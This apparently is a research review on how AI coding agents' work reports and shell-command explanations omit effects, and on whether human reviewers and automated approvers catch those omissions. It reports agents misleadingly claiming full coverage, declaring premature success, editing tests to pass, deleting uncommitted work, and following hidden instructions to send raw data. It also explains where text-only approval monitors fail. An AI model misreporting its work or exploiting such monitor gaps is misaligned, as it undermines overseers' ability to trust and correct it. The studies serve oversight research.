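In one report on the payments service, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" and listed the parts it had inspected. According to Smyth and colleagues, every number in its statement was true. But compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the agent had never opened 85 of the files. A developer could easily read "all 221 modules" as a description of the review. The report missed two of the four planted defects.

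Across the tasks, agents that opened every file missed 32.4 per cent of the planted defects. Agents that did not disclose a gap in their coverage missed 42.0 per cent, and those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2 per cent. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8 per cent, but their readers knew that someone still had to look at the rest.

When agents worked more thoroughly, they produced fewer misleading reports but were no more open about the gaps that remained. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers either required or forbade the agent to hand parts of the review to subagents, which are additional agents working under it. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. The misleading share of those incomplete reviews rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent, but the number of misleading reports still fell from about 276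 to about 183.

The judge in this study assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict every time in 91.1 per cent of cases. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right. Most of the disagreements were over whether to count a run as a false claim or an undisclosed gap, so the combined misleading rate is more reliable than the separate rates for each.

These rates come from tasks designed to be demanding. Smyth and colleagues used large, scattered collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior, and they caution against applying the rates to all agent work. They also measured agents' failure to mention work they had not done, which differs from failing to mention something that a command such as `git clean -fdx` will do. Agents might be better at disclosing one than the other, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

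### What developers complained about

Ordinary work has no planted defects, so Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, relied on developers' objections to identify failures. They collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories and used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected or pushed back against the agent. A second model pass removed poorly supported cases, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human annotators judged 93 per cent of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

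Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58 per cent of these episodes. The share of sessions may differ, since one session can contain several episodes and another none. The figure is also not the error rate for all work reports, because the episodes come only from conversations in which something had already annoyed the developer.

The category consists mainly of premature claims of success, in which an agent says that a feature works or a deployment went through and the developer's next message shows otherwise. An omitted side effect would appear in the data only if the developer discovered it and complained in the same conversation. The data would therefore miss cases where the developer never noticed that `.env` was gone, or found out a week later.

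This also makes it hard to take comfort in the rarity of serious damage. Tang and colleagues classified 90.50 per cent of episodes as leading only to lost effort or trust, and found just 11 with damage to a system that was hard to reverse. The 11 include a case in which an agent rewrote Git history and deleted uncommitted work. These figures cover only damage that was visible in the conversation, so they leave out any deletion that nobody has noticed yet.

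Over time, the rate of misalignment per user message fell, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. This increase in share was statistically significant for all sessions combined, but not for code editor or terminal sessions separately. Part of the increase may be due to a shift towards terminal sessions, which became more common in the later months and had a higher share of inaccurate self-reporting (26.66 per cent of episodes, against 20.36 per cent in editors).

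Tang and colleagues' data include 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used. The two studies address different questions using some of the same conversations, so neither independently confirms the other.

### Descriptions of code changes

Coding agents often write the description that comes with a pull request, which is a proposal to add a set of changes to a project. Researchers can compare this description with a full record of the changed lines. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, did this for 23,247 pull requests by five agents. They gave each a similarity score based on whether the description's length suited the size of the change, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the kind of task. By this score, 406 pull requests (1.7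 per cent) had descriptions that were highly inconsistent with their code.

On 600 hand-labelled pull requests, the score found only 54.8 per cent of the mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were false alarms. It would also tend to pass accurate descriptions that leave out a dangerous side effect. For example, a long description of a large change could omit one line that makes a private folder public, yet still have a suitable length, name the right types of file and fit the task.

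The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched pull requests by hand. The most common fault, at 45.4 per cent, was describing changes that the agent had not made. Leaving out significant changes came second, at 22.0 per cent, though it made up 52.8 per cent of the mismatches for the agent in Cursor. Multiplying 22.0 per cent by 1.7 per cent would not give an overall omission rate, because the hand-sorted group includes partial mismatches, which the 1.7 per cent excludes.

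Two other studies give a more favorable picture. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* found agents' descriptions (*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, 2026)

 to be generally coherent with the code they describe. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people and found that agents' descriptions were only slightly less similar to the underlying changes, at 0.86 against 0.88. Similarity in wording or meaning is a poor test of completeness, though. Adding one sentence about a deleted table to a page-long description would barely change its score, but could change a reviewer's decision.

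### Descriptions written before a tool runs

For text written in advance, the closest measurement is of tool descriptions rather than command explanations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and each tool normally comes with a description that the model reads before choosing it. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 17,030 of these descriptions with the tools' code. They counted a description as inconsistent if it misstated the tool's purpose or if the code had effects that the description did not disclose. The second condition is close to a recall below 1.

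Their checker, which combines program analysis with a language model, flagged 1,907 tools, or 11.2 per cent of those checked. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8 per cent of the flagged tools, or about 2.8 per cent of all the tools checked. The checker was right on about 97 per cent of 400 human-labelled examples.

Even this figure doesn't measure how often descriptions leave out dangerous effects. The category covers heavy use of computing resources as well as changed data and leaks, and some of the effects may be harmless, such as a weather tool remembering which city the user asked about. More importantly, developers supply a tool's description once for every future use, while a coding agent writes a new explanation for a particular command on a particular machine. The agent may therefore have more information about the circumstances but less time to check the code.

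### What carries over to command explanations

None of these percentages is a sensible estimate of how often command explanations leave things out. A work report may have to cover dozens of actions, while an explanation covers one command, so the length limits that push omission above 90 per cent in work reports may not apply. But an agent explaining a command before running it hasn't seen the output, as an agent writing a work report has.

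Results also differ on how readily agents disclose a problem they have information about. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that handle tasks such as cancelling a flight reservation. A search displayed one matching reservation but reported two matches, so the agent might cancel the wrong one. When the action could be undone, 12 of 13 older models went ahead at least sometimes, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The omitted information was a doubt about the target rather than a side effect, but the agents had been shown it.

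By contrast, the *Truthgate* (2026) pilot found no hidden failures in 36 runs of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on code repairs whose tests could not all pass. In nine runs the model edited the contradictory test and declared the job done, but it reported the edit. With so few runs, the true rate of hidden failures on this setup could still be as high as about 8 per cent. Rates evidently vary widely across models, tasks and prompts, and the effect of instructions to be honest needs separate evidence.

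The weakness of measures that count only false claims does carry over to command explanations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), for example, defines unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims, which excludes a report that omits a deletion but is otherwise correct.

*Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) includes a more suitable measure, though it is for customer-service agents. Its coding scheme records whether an agent states the consequences of a decision, including irreversible ones, when the user has to decide. For shell commands, scorers would also need the independent list of effects.

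Which commands are counted would matter as much as how their explanations are scored. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 1,148 irreversible-pattern calls in SWE-chat had a material effect and came with an explanation, and that half of those explanations left the effect out. The 574 omissions would be only 0.16 per cent of all tool calls, but a reviewer of one of those commands would have just an even chance of learning about the effect from its explanation.

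## Whether reviewers notice what is missing

An omission in a command explanation does no damage if the reviewer catches it. Someone who reads "Remove untracked build files" above `git clean -fdx` can still look up the flags, realize the command would also delete the `.env` file, and refuse. No published experiment appears to have measured how often reviewers do this. Researchers have tested whether people refuse dangerous commands they can read in full, and whether they approve fewer harmful actions when the screen shows more information. Older psychology research also examines how people deal with missing information, mostly about cars, bicycles and symbols on cards.

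### Dangerous commands in plain view

The largest test comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

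Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. With this many testers, random error in the human figure is about two percentage points either way.

About 17 per cent of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who met it after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people and doesn't show that fatigue caused the drop. Anthropic does not say whether the command's position in the session was random, and testers who get through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the approvals, because about 83 per cent of testers approved the command even early in a session.

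The danger in this study was visible in the command text, so the study measures how often people miss or ignore something in front of them. It doesn't isolate the effect of leaving something out of an explanation. Anthropic also doesn't say what explanation, if any, accompanied the command. If the command deleted the tester's home folder, for example, and the explanation said so, the result would suggest that even a complete explanation does little for people who have stopped reading. If the prompt still showed the explanation of the harmless command that the dangerous one replaced, some testers may have believed it and looked no further.

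The test environment could have biased the result in either direction. Testers might have been careless because they had none of their own work to lose, or careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic published the study in support of making automated approval the default, and its article doesn't list the commands. It's also unclear how much the testers knew about shells. The article calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them developers. Willison accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behavior, but he asks for independent confirmation of a different claim in the article, about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads.

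### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic reports that people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Anthropic takes the 97 per cent as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, but the rate would be high even if everyone read carefully. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

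The comparison with plans is more informative because it shows that users do object to some of what Claude Code shows them. They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval before starting work. But developers may reject a plan over a matter of preference, such as which library to use or what to do first, without having spotted any danger. We therefore can't infer from the rejection rate whether users would notice a risk that the plan left out.

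Many commands never reach a reviewer. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of users have either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode. A better explanation can't affect whether these commands run, because nobody is asked to approve them.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them, and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A quarter said they concentrate on the command or title. About three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, but they must first recognise such a request, and an explanation that mentions only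 "build files" may not alert them.

These are self-reports, and people probably overstate their care. In a slightly larger sample from the same survey, 73.0 per cent claimed to fully understand what their agents do. One of the 18 people Salerno and colleagues interviewed described approving an action and then seeing the agent do something other than what they had expected. That is close to the situation here, although it is unclear from the interview whether an explanation caused the wrong expectation.

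### Four approval screens

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) varied what reviewers could see. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The description "Send report.csv to the auditor" would be true, and the auditor is an approved recipient, but the description would leave out the one fact that matters, that the file contains the raw invoice rows.

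Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions, for 960 decisions in all. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens, with 20 volunteers per screen. The first screen had a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments, such as the file and the recipient. The third added the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps in a composed consequence statement. In the invoice example, this statement described the attachment as coming from raw invoice rows and explained that sending it would transfer it to the auditor, without labeling the action a violation.

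| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 23.4 s |
| Restrictions and full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 38.6 s |
| Composed consequence statement | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 33.2 s |

Between the first screen and the last, approvals of unsafe requests fell by about 31 percentage points and approvals of harmless ones by about 6. So the reviewers with more information were better at telling the two kinds of request apart, though they took about twice as long.

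Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the benefit of combining them into one statement is uncertain. After adjusting for task type, workflow length and differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. For harmless requests, the estimate was a fall of 1.7 points, and that interval also includes no effect.

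This is probably the closest evidence that a fuller account leads to better decisions, but the study didn't vary completeness alone, because the third screen introduced the user's restrictions and the history together. A reviewer who sees "summary totals only" in the user's own words has reason to suspect any attachment, even without working through the log. The tasks were also office work (email and calendars, shared documents, purchasing), not shell commands.

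Hossain and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through social media. They did not publicly register their analysis plan before collecting data, and they describe the results as exploratory. Half of the requests were harmful, a far higher share than a developer would normally see, and the participants' only task was to approve or deny them. This may partly explain why people with the least informative screen still refused 45 per cent of unsafe requests, while so few of Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command. The tasks and participants differed too much for a firmer comparison.

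Even with the consequence statement, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers did no better with the statement than with the log, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 for each. Shell commands can have the same structure, for example when a Makefile calls a script that calls another script. A single sentence about the result may not convince a reviewer or show where the result comes from.

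### Why an absence is hard to see

Consumer psychologists use the term "omission neglect" for people's failure to allow for information they haven't received. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003) ran three experiments on one likely cause, people's tendency to give too much weight to the information they have.

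In the third experiment, 98 business students read a transcript that praised a car for three features, such as its reliability. They then divided 100 percentage points among a list of features according to importance. One group's list contained the three features and an entry for "all other attributes". The other group's list also included six more features. The length of the list shouldn't affect the importance of the original three, because students with the short list can count the other six under "all other attributes". But the short-list group gave the three features 80.8 points, and the long-list group gave them 34.7. The short-list group also rated the car more highly, at 1.65 against 0.31 on a scale from −4 to 4.

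Sanbonmatsu and colleagues modelled this on a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, who asked people how often various faults prevent a car from starting. When the researchers removed three of six faults from the list, participants mostly raised their estimates for the remaining faults, though they should have added the removed faults' share to "all other problems".

A command explanation is a similar list, often with one entry. A reviewer who reads "Remove untracked build files" may treat that as nearly everything `git clean -fdx` does, without deciding that the other effects are unimportant. The reviewer may not even notice how little the explanation covers. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe a 1992 study in which people with little or moderate knowledge of cameras rated a camera about as highly, and as confidently, after reading about a few good features as after reading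 about many.

People may miss omissions partly because they assume that a cooperative speaker mentions whatever is relevant, so they take silence to mean there is nothing to add. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, since people who knew the subject well were less affected. For command explanations, this assumption about relevance could become stronger with a better agent. If an agent usually warns about deletions, a reviewer has some reason to take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

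People and animals learn more easily from the presence of something than from its absence, which is called the feature-positive effect. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes the standard demonstration by Newman, Wolff and Hearst from 1980. Participants looked at cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and then learned the right answer. For one group, the good cards were those with a triangle, and for the other, those without one. The first group needed 17.8 cards on average to discover the rule, and the second needed 62.9.

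These participants got an answer after every card. A developer who approves `git clean -fdx` may not notice until the next week that the database is gone, and may then blame something else. It should therefore be even harder for the developer to learn from experience that a sentence missing from an explanation can precede a loss.

Not everyone finds it harder to notice what is absent than what is present. Rassin gave 82 students ten puzzles, five that depended on a symbol's presence and five that depended on its absence. They solved an average of 2.93 of the first kind and 2.52 of the second. About 40 per cent did better with presences, 40 per cent did equally well on both, and 20 per cent did better with absences. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2017) found that some participants corrected fully for information they couldn't see, while many formed beliefs as if it did not exist.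 Some reviewers may therefore notice omissions.

Reviewers may also notice a gap and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* reports that people in a series of experiments were too forgiving when a seller deliberately withheld information, and that those who notice such a gap may not ask why it is there. A reviewer might likewise see that an explanation doesn't mention ignored files and conclude that there aren't any worth mentioning.

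Some conditions make omissions easier to notice. In the second experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 83 students read about a car with three good features, and some also read about another car with six different ones. Students who saw only the first car named its three features as important more often than the other six. This difference disappeared among students who saw both cars. By analogy, a prompt that showed `git clean -fd` beside `git clean -fdx` might make a reviewer think about ignored files, since the only difference between the commands is whether Git deletes them. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* found that people detect omissions more readily when a judgment is near rather than distant. Reviewers at an approval prompt are deciding about something that will happen in the next second, so they may do better than people who rate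 imaginary cars. Neither idea seems to have been tested with commands.

### Clearer displays and misplaced confidence

If reviewers overlook what is missing, a better display might help them find it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using an agent that browses the web and records its steps in a trace of text and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

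One task in the first study was to work out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants caught the error 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. The tasks differed between the displays, so the comparison is rough.

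For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the evidence in the trace. Participants judged whether answers were correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, using the new display for some tasks and the ordinary trace for others. Their accuracy was 72.9 per cent with the ordinary trace and 77.1 per cent with the new display, a difference of two answers out of 48. Average confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60.

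Hedges' g expresses such differences relative to how much the scores vary, with 0.2 counting as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. It was 0.18 for accuracy and 0.56 for confidence. The largest effect on confidence, 0.85, was among people who had accepted a wrong answer, who were more confident in it with the new display. All of these estimates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for overall confidence runs from −1.19 to 2.51, and the one for confidence in wrong answers only just excludes zero.

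The participants' comments help explain why a neat summary can mislead. One person couldn't tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." They could check the report's precision but not its recall. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks beside the requirements may have made this worse, because a wrongly ticked requirement looks the same as a correctly ticked one.

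Some participants did notice when something was missing if the display had a place for it. Two became suspicious when the section for assumptions was nearly or completely empty. Another praised the list of requirements because it showed what the agent had failed to find, which the other two summaries didn't. An approval prompt with a line for "files this command will delete" could have a similar effect, at least if an empty line means someone has checked.

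Reviewers can also work hard and still check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised agents whose work sometimes contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the rate at which they found defects varied substantially. A reviewer makes the same mistake by confirming that `git clean -fdx` removes the build folder without checking what else it deletes.

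### Reviewers who can read the raw command

An experienced developer might reply that these omissions don't matter much, because the approval prompt also shows the command, and anyone who knows what `-x` does will see the danger.

There is some evidence that people who know a subject are less likely to overlook what a description leaves out. In the first experiment by Sanbonmatsu and colleagues, 171 students read four comments about a bicycle and then listed the features that matter in a bicycle. Those who knew little about bicycles named an average of 2.31 of the features they had just read about and 1.00 of four others that the researchers had left out. The knowledgeable students named 2.22 and 1.78, which was not a reliable difference. They apparently relied on their own list of features. But there were only 18 of them, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. A shell expert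 may similarly ask which files any deletion command covers before reading an explanation of it.

That protects experts only when they read the command, and many say they often don't. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 201 developers, found that among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Careful habits with code evidently don't always carry over to commands. The 65 developers who worked on systems where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action. These are again self-reports, and such developers may simply be franker or may handle more prompts.

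OpenAI's *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) warns that when prompts are frequent, users may approve commands they don't fully understand, because they lack expertise, are tired, or both. It gives no figure for how often this happens.

Some effects, such as those of `make clean`, are invisible even to an expert who reads every character of the command. An expert knows to check the Makefile, but whether they do depends on how much time they have and how routine the command looks. A developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that approvals defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

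The reply holds when an expert reads the command and the effect is in its text. It also leaves open whether the explanation changes how experts read. A short, plausible label might save them from studying a harmless command or lead them to skip a dangerous one. The studies here can't distinguish these possibilities because none of them showed people the same command with different explanations.

### The missing experiment

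Hossain and colleagues call for a study that presents deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measures whether reviewers catch them. For shell commands, the basic version would need three groups. Everyone would see the same dangerous command, such as `git clean -fdx` in a folder with a `.env` file and a local database. One group would get a complete explanation ("Delete the build folder, `.env` and the local database"), another an incomplete one ("Remove untracked build files") and the last none. If R is the share of each group that refuses the command, two differences are of interest:

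> Benefit of completeness = R(complete) − R(incomplete)
>
> False reassurance = R(none) − R(incomplete)

Suppose 40 per cent of reviewers refuse the command when given the complete explanation, 8 per cent when given the incomplete one and 14 per cent when given none. The benefit of completeness would be 32 points. False reassurance would be 6 points, so the true but incomplete explanation would be more harmful than no explanation. If instead about 14 per cent refused in every group, the wording would hardly matter, and it would be better to work on measures that don't rely on people reading explanations than to improve the explanations.

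Anthropic's method of changing only the text of one prompt would suit this experiment because it would put nobody's files at risk. Each participant should see only one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Otherwise participants would learn to expect danger, as they may have when half of the requests were harmful. The researchers should put that command at a random position in the session to separate the effect of a long session from the habits of people who work quickly.

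A complete explanation is usually longer than an incomplete one, and length alone might make people stop and read. The incomplete version therefore needs extra details that are true but harmless, so that both take about as long to read. One such detail is that the build folder contains compiled files, which the next build will recreate.

The researchers should also count refusals of harmless commands. They could show some participants the same request and command in a copy of the project where Git will delete only the build folder, so the explanation "Remove untracked build files" is complete. Reviewers who see that explanation in both projects can tell them apart only by looking at the folder or asking the agent, so the researchers should record these checks as well as the final answer. If an explanation leads people to refuse in both projects, it has made them nervous but no better informed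 about what the command will delete.

The experiment would need far more people than most of the studies described here. If 13.6 per cent refuse with an incomplete explanation, as in Anthropic's test, each group would need roughly 140 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rise to 20 per cent would take about 540 people per group, or about 1,600 across all three groups.

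The researchers would test the experts' reply by measuring each participant's knowledge of the shell beforehand and adding a second command, `make clean`, with a Makefile that deletes the source code. If experts need no explanation, the three versions should make little difference to them for `git clean -fdx`, whose flags show what it can delete. For `make clean`, the complete explanation should help both experts and beginners, except those who open the Makefile.

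## Finding a command's effects without the agent's explanation

A reviewer can open the Makefile before approving `make clean` instead of relying on the agent's explanation. Software can also check a command's effects independently, by analysing the command's text, having a model predict the result, or running the command in a sandbox and recording what changes. These methods differ mainly in how much of the project and the machine they take into account, and that determines which omissions they can expose.

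### Reading the command

A text analyser splits a command into programs, flags and paths and looks up each part in a table of known effects. For `git clean -fdx`, a good table would include the effect of `-x`, which the explanation "Remove untracked build files" leaves out. The analyser still wouldn't find the name `.env`, because it isn't in the command.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe an analyser that decides whether a single Linux shell command may run. It receives the command and a few facts about the machine, such as the location of the project folder, but not the user's request or the conversation. CARE parses the command and gives it scores between 0 and 1 for the program and its flags, the paths, any match with 139 known risky patterns, and the command's structure. Reading an ordinary system file gets a low path score. Writing to that file gets a high one, as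 does any access to a file of secrets. CARE then adds up the scores:

> Risk = 0.3 × program + 0.3 × paths + 0.3 × patterns + 0.1 × structure

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. For scores in between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough alone, and otherwise a language model decides. One test command, which would start a script when the shell closed, scored 0.60 for its program and 0 for everything else. The program score has a weight of 0.3, so the total was 0.18. The language model therefore made the decision, and it correctly blocked the command.

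On 549 test commands, CARE caught 167 of the 220 dangerous ones (75.9 per cent) and blocked 3 of the 329 safe ones (0.9 per cent). A language model that judged every command by itself caught 67.3 per cent and blocked 11.3 per cent of the safe ones. Liu and colleagues also apply CARE's rates to 10,000 commands of which 1 per cent are dangerous. CARE would stop about 76 dangerous commands, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones, so more than half of its blocks would be mistakes.

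CARE produces a decision with supporting evidence, not a list of effects to compare with an explanation. LM Studio's *How Auto Review works in Bionic* (2026) describes an analyser that comes closer to producing one. Bionic is LM Studio's agent, and its analyser first extracts what a command could do in the worst case. One of LM Studio's examples has two lines:

```
base=$(git merge-base HEAD main)
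git diff $base > changes.patch
```

The first line finds the latest commit that two branches share, and the second saves the differences since that commit to a file. The analyser lists two Git commands and one file that the shell will write, `changes.patch`. It also records that `base` will contain either the output of the first Git command or nothing, if that command fails. It then checks each part against rules that define when a program is safe. For example, `node --version` passes, but `node` in general does not, because it can run any JavaScript file.

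When the analyser finds something it can't interpret, it records an "unknown" and does not approve the command. A second model then reviews the command, and a person may have to decide. The agent could also report unknown effects in its explanation, for example "Runs the project's setup script, whose effects nobody has checked". That would help a reviewer more than a confident account of the script's purpose.

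Approval by Bionic's analyser still depends on LM Studio's assumptions that `git` is the real Git and that nobody has configured the software maliciously. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a stricter standard for interpreting a command's text. A command may run without approval only if the analyser reads every character exactly as every supported shell would. The harness it describes does not yet meet this standard.

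People wrote the rules describing commands' effects for both CARE and Bionic, but *Caruca* (2025) presents a way to derive such rules by running the commands. The method records each command's system calls (its requests to the operating system) and compares the files before and after. A text analyser could then use the results without running the command again.

### What the text can't settle

The command `make clean && make` can delete compiled files in one project and source code in another, but an analyser that sees only the command has to give the same answer for both. If A(c, w) stands for the actual effects of command c in workspace w, and f(c) for the analyser's answer, then:

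> If A(c, w₁) ≠ A(c, w₂), then f(c) ≠ A(c, w₁) or f(c) ≠ A(c, w₂)

Any definite answer is wrong for at least one of the projects, and a larger table or a better parser would not change that. The analyser can avoid the error only by answering "unknown".

It could also open the Makefile and follow the scripts it calls. This settles many more cases, but compiled programs are hard to read, and no general method can work out what every program will do. That limit goes back to Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop. Even simple, readable code can have different effects depending on which folders are junctions or what a database contains.

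*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 52 of them, a filter that checked a command's wording and not its effects contributed to the misuse. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. People tend to publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't show how often filters fail in ordinary use.

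To measure how well approvers distinguish commands with the same text, Wu and colleagues gave each of their 102 dangerous tasks a safe twin. In one pair, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running `./run.sh`. Both versions of the script create the staging files, but the dangerous one also overwrites the source file `src/app.js` with the comment `// removed`. The request, the command and all the other files are identical. "Run the deployment script" would therefore explain the safe version completely but leave out the overwritten source file in the dangerous one.

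If an approver can't detect the difference, it should block both versions about equally often. This is what happened with the approvers that relied on text:

| Approver | Harmful command blocked | Same command blocked in safe twin |
|---|---|---|
| CARE | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| TS-Guard, a model that scores proposed actions | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a safety classifier | 14.7% | 15.7% |

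CARE caught three-quarters of the dangerous commands in its own test but almost none here, probably because its test drew mainly on collections of attack commands, where the danger is usually in the text. Stricter settings catch more of those commands. Without the language model, lowering CARE's threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 75.9 to 96.8 per cent, but also raised the share of safe commands blocked from 1.8 to 23.1 per cent. When each dangerous command has a safe twin, a stricter text-only approver would block more of both versions.

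### Dry runs

Some programs can preview their own effects, as Git does with `git clean -n`. Unlike a text analyser, they can take the machine's current state into account. PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, has a general preview option, `-WhatIf`. In an example by Marquette (2020), a deletion command with this option prints the operation, "Remove File", and the file's path, but deletes nothing. Microsoft's *Handling WhatIf and Confirm in cmdlets* requires support for `-WhatIf` in every cmdlet (PowerShell's built-in style of command) that changes the system.

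The preview is complete only if the command's developer has implemented it correctly. Microsoft warns developers not to trust that everything a function calls will inherit the `-WhatIf` setting. JDH IT Solutions notes that external command-line tools don't recognise it, so the function's developer has to add support. Suppose a cleanup function deletes old files with a PowerShell command and then calls an external program to empty a cache. The preview may list the old files but not the cache. Unless the developer has guarded against it, the external program will run during the preview and empty the cache.

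Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure, has a similar command, `terraform plan`. It lists the servers, databases and other resources that Terraform would create, change or destroy. But developers can attach scripts to a resource, and the plan does not show what those scripts will do.

A dry run still relies on the program to report its own effects. For a widely used tool such as Git, that report is good evidence, because users would probably notice if it left files out. A script written last week for one project may not have a dry-run option.

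### Predicting the effects

A language model can read the code behind a command and predict what it will do. Wu and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-5.6-luna read the command and the contents of the working folder. It followed references to other files up to three levels deep, within a limit of 16 files and 32 KB, but couldn't read compiled programs. It then passed its predictions to an approver, the same model in a separate role.

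A model can predict a command's effects without running it, so a wrong prediction does no damage by itself. Its predictions can also include consequences that are hard to test safely, such as other people downloading a published package. But they can miss real effects and include ones that will never occur, so explanations based on them could have low recall, low precision or both.

*SafePred* (2026) found that predicted consequences help a safety check recognise long-term risks when agents operate a computer. In other settings, however, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that giving predictions more influence over an agent's actions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and environments, some agents completed fewer tasks, and the checks cost substantially more.

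### Running the command before approval

Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, observes the effects by running each command before the approver decides. The agent works in a Docker container with no network access, and Caper handles each command as follows:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there while a tracing program records the system calls, such as requests to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The agent doesn't see the output yet.
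3. Caper compares the files before and after, and condenses the trace into an effects report.
4. The approver, a separate model, reads the user's task, the conversation, the command and the effects report. It then allows or blocks the command.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

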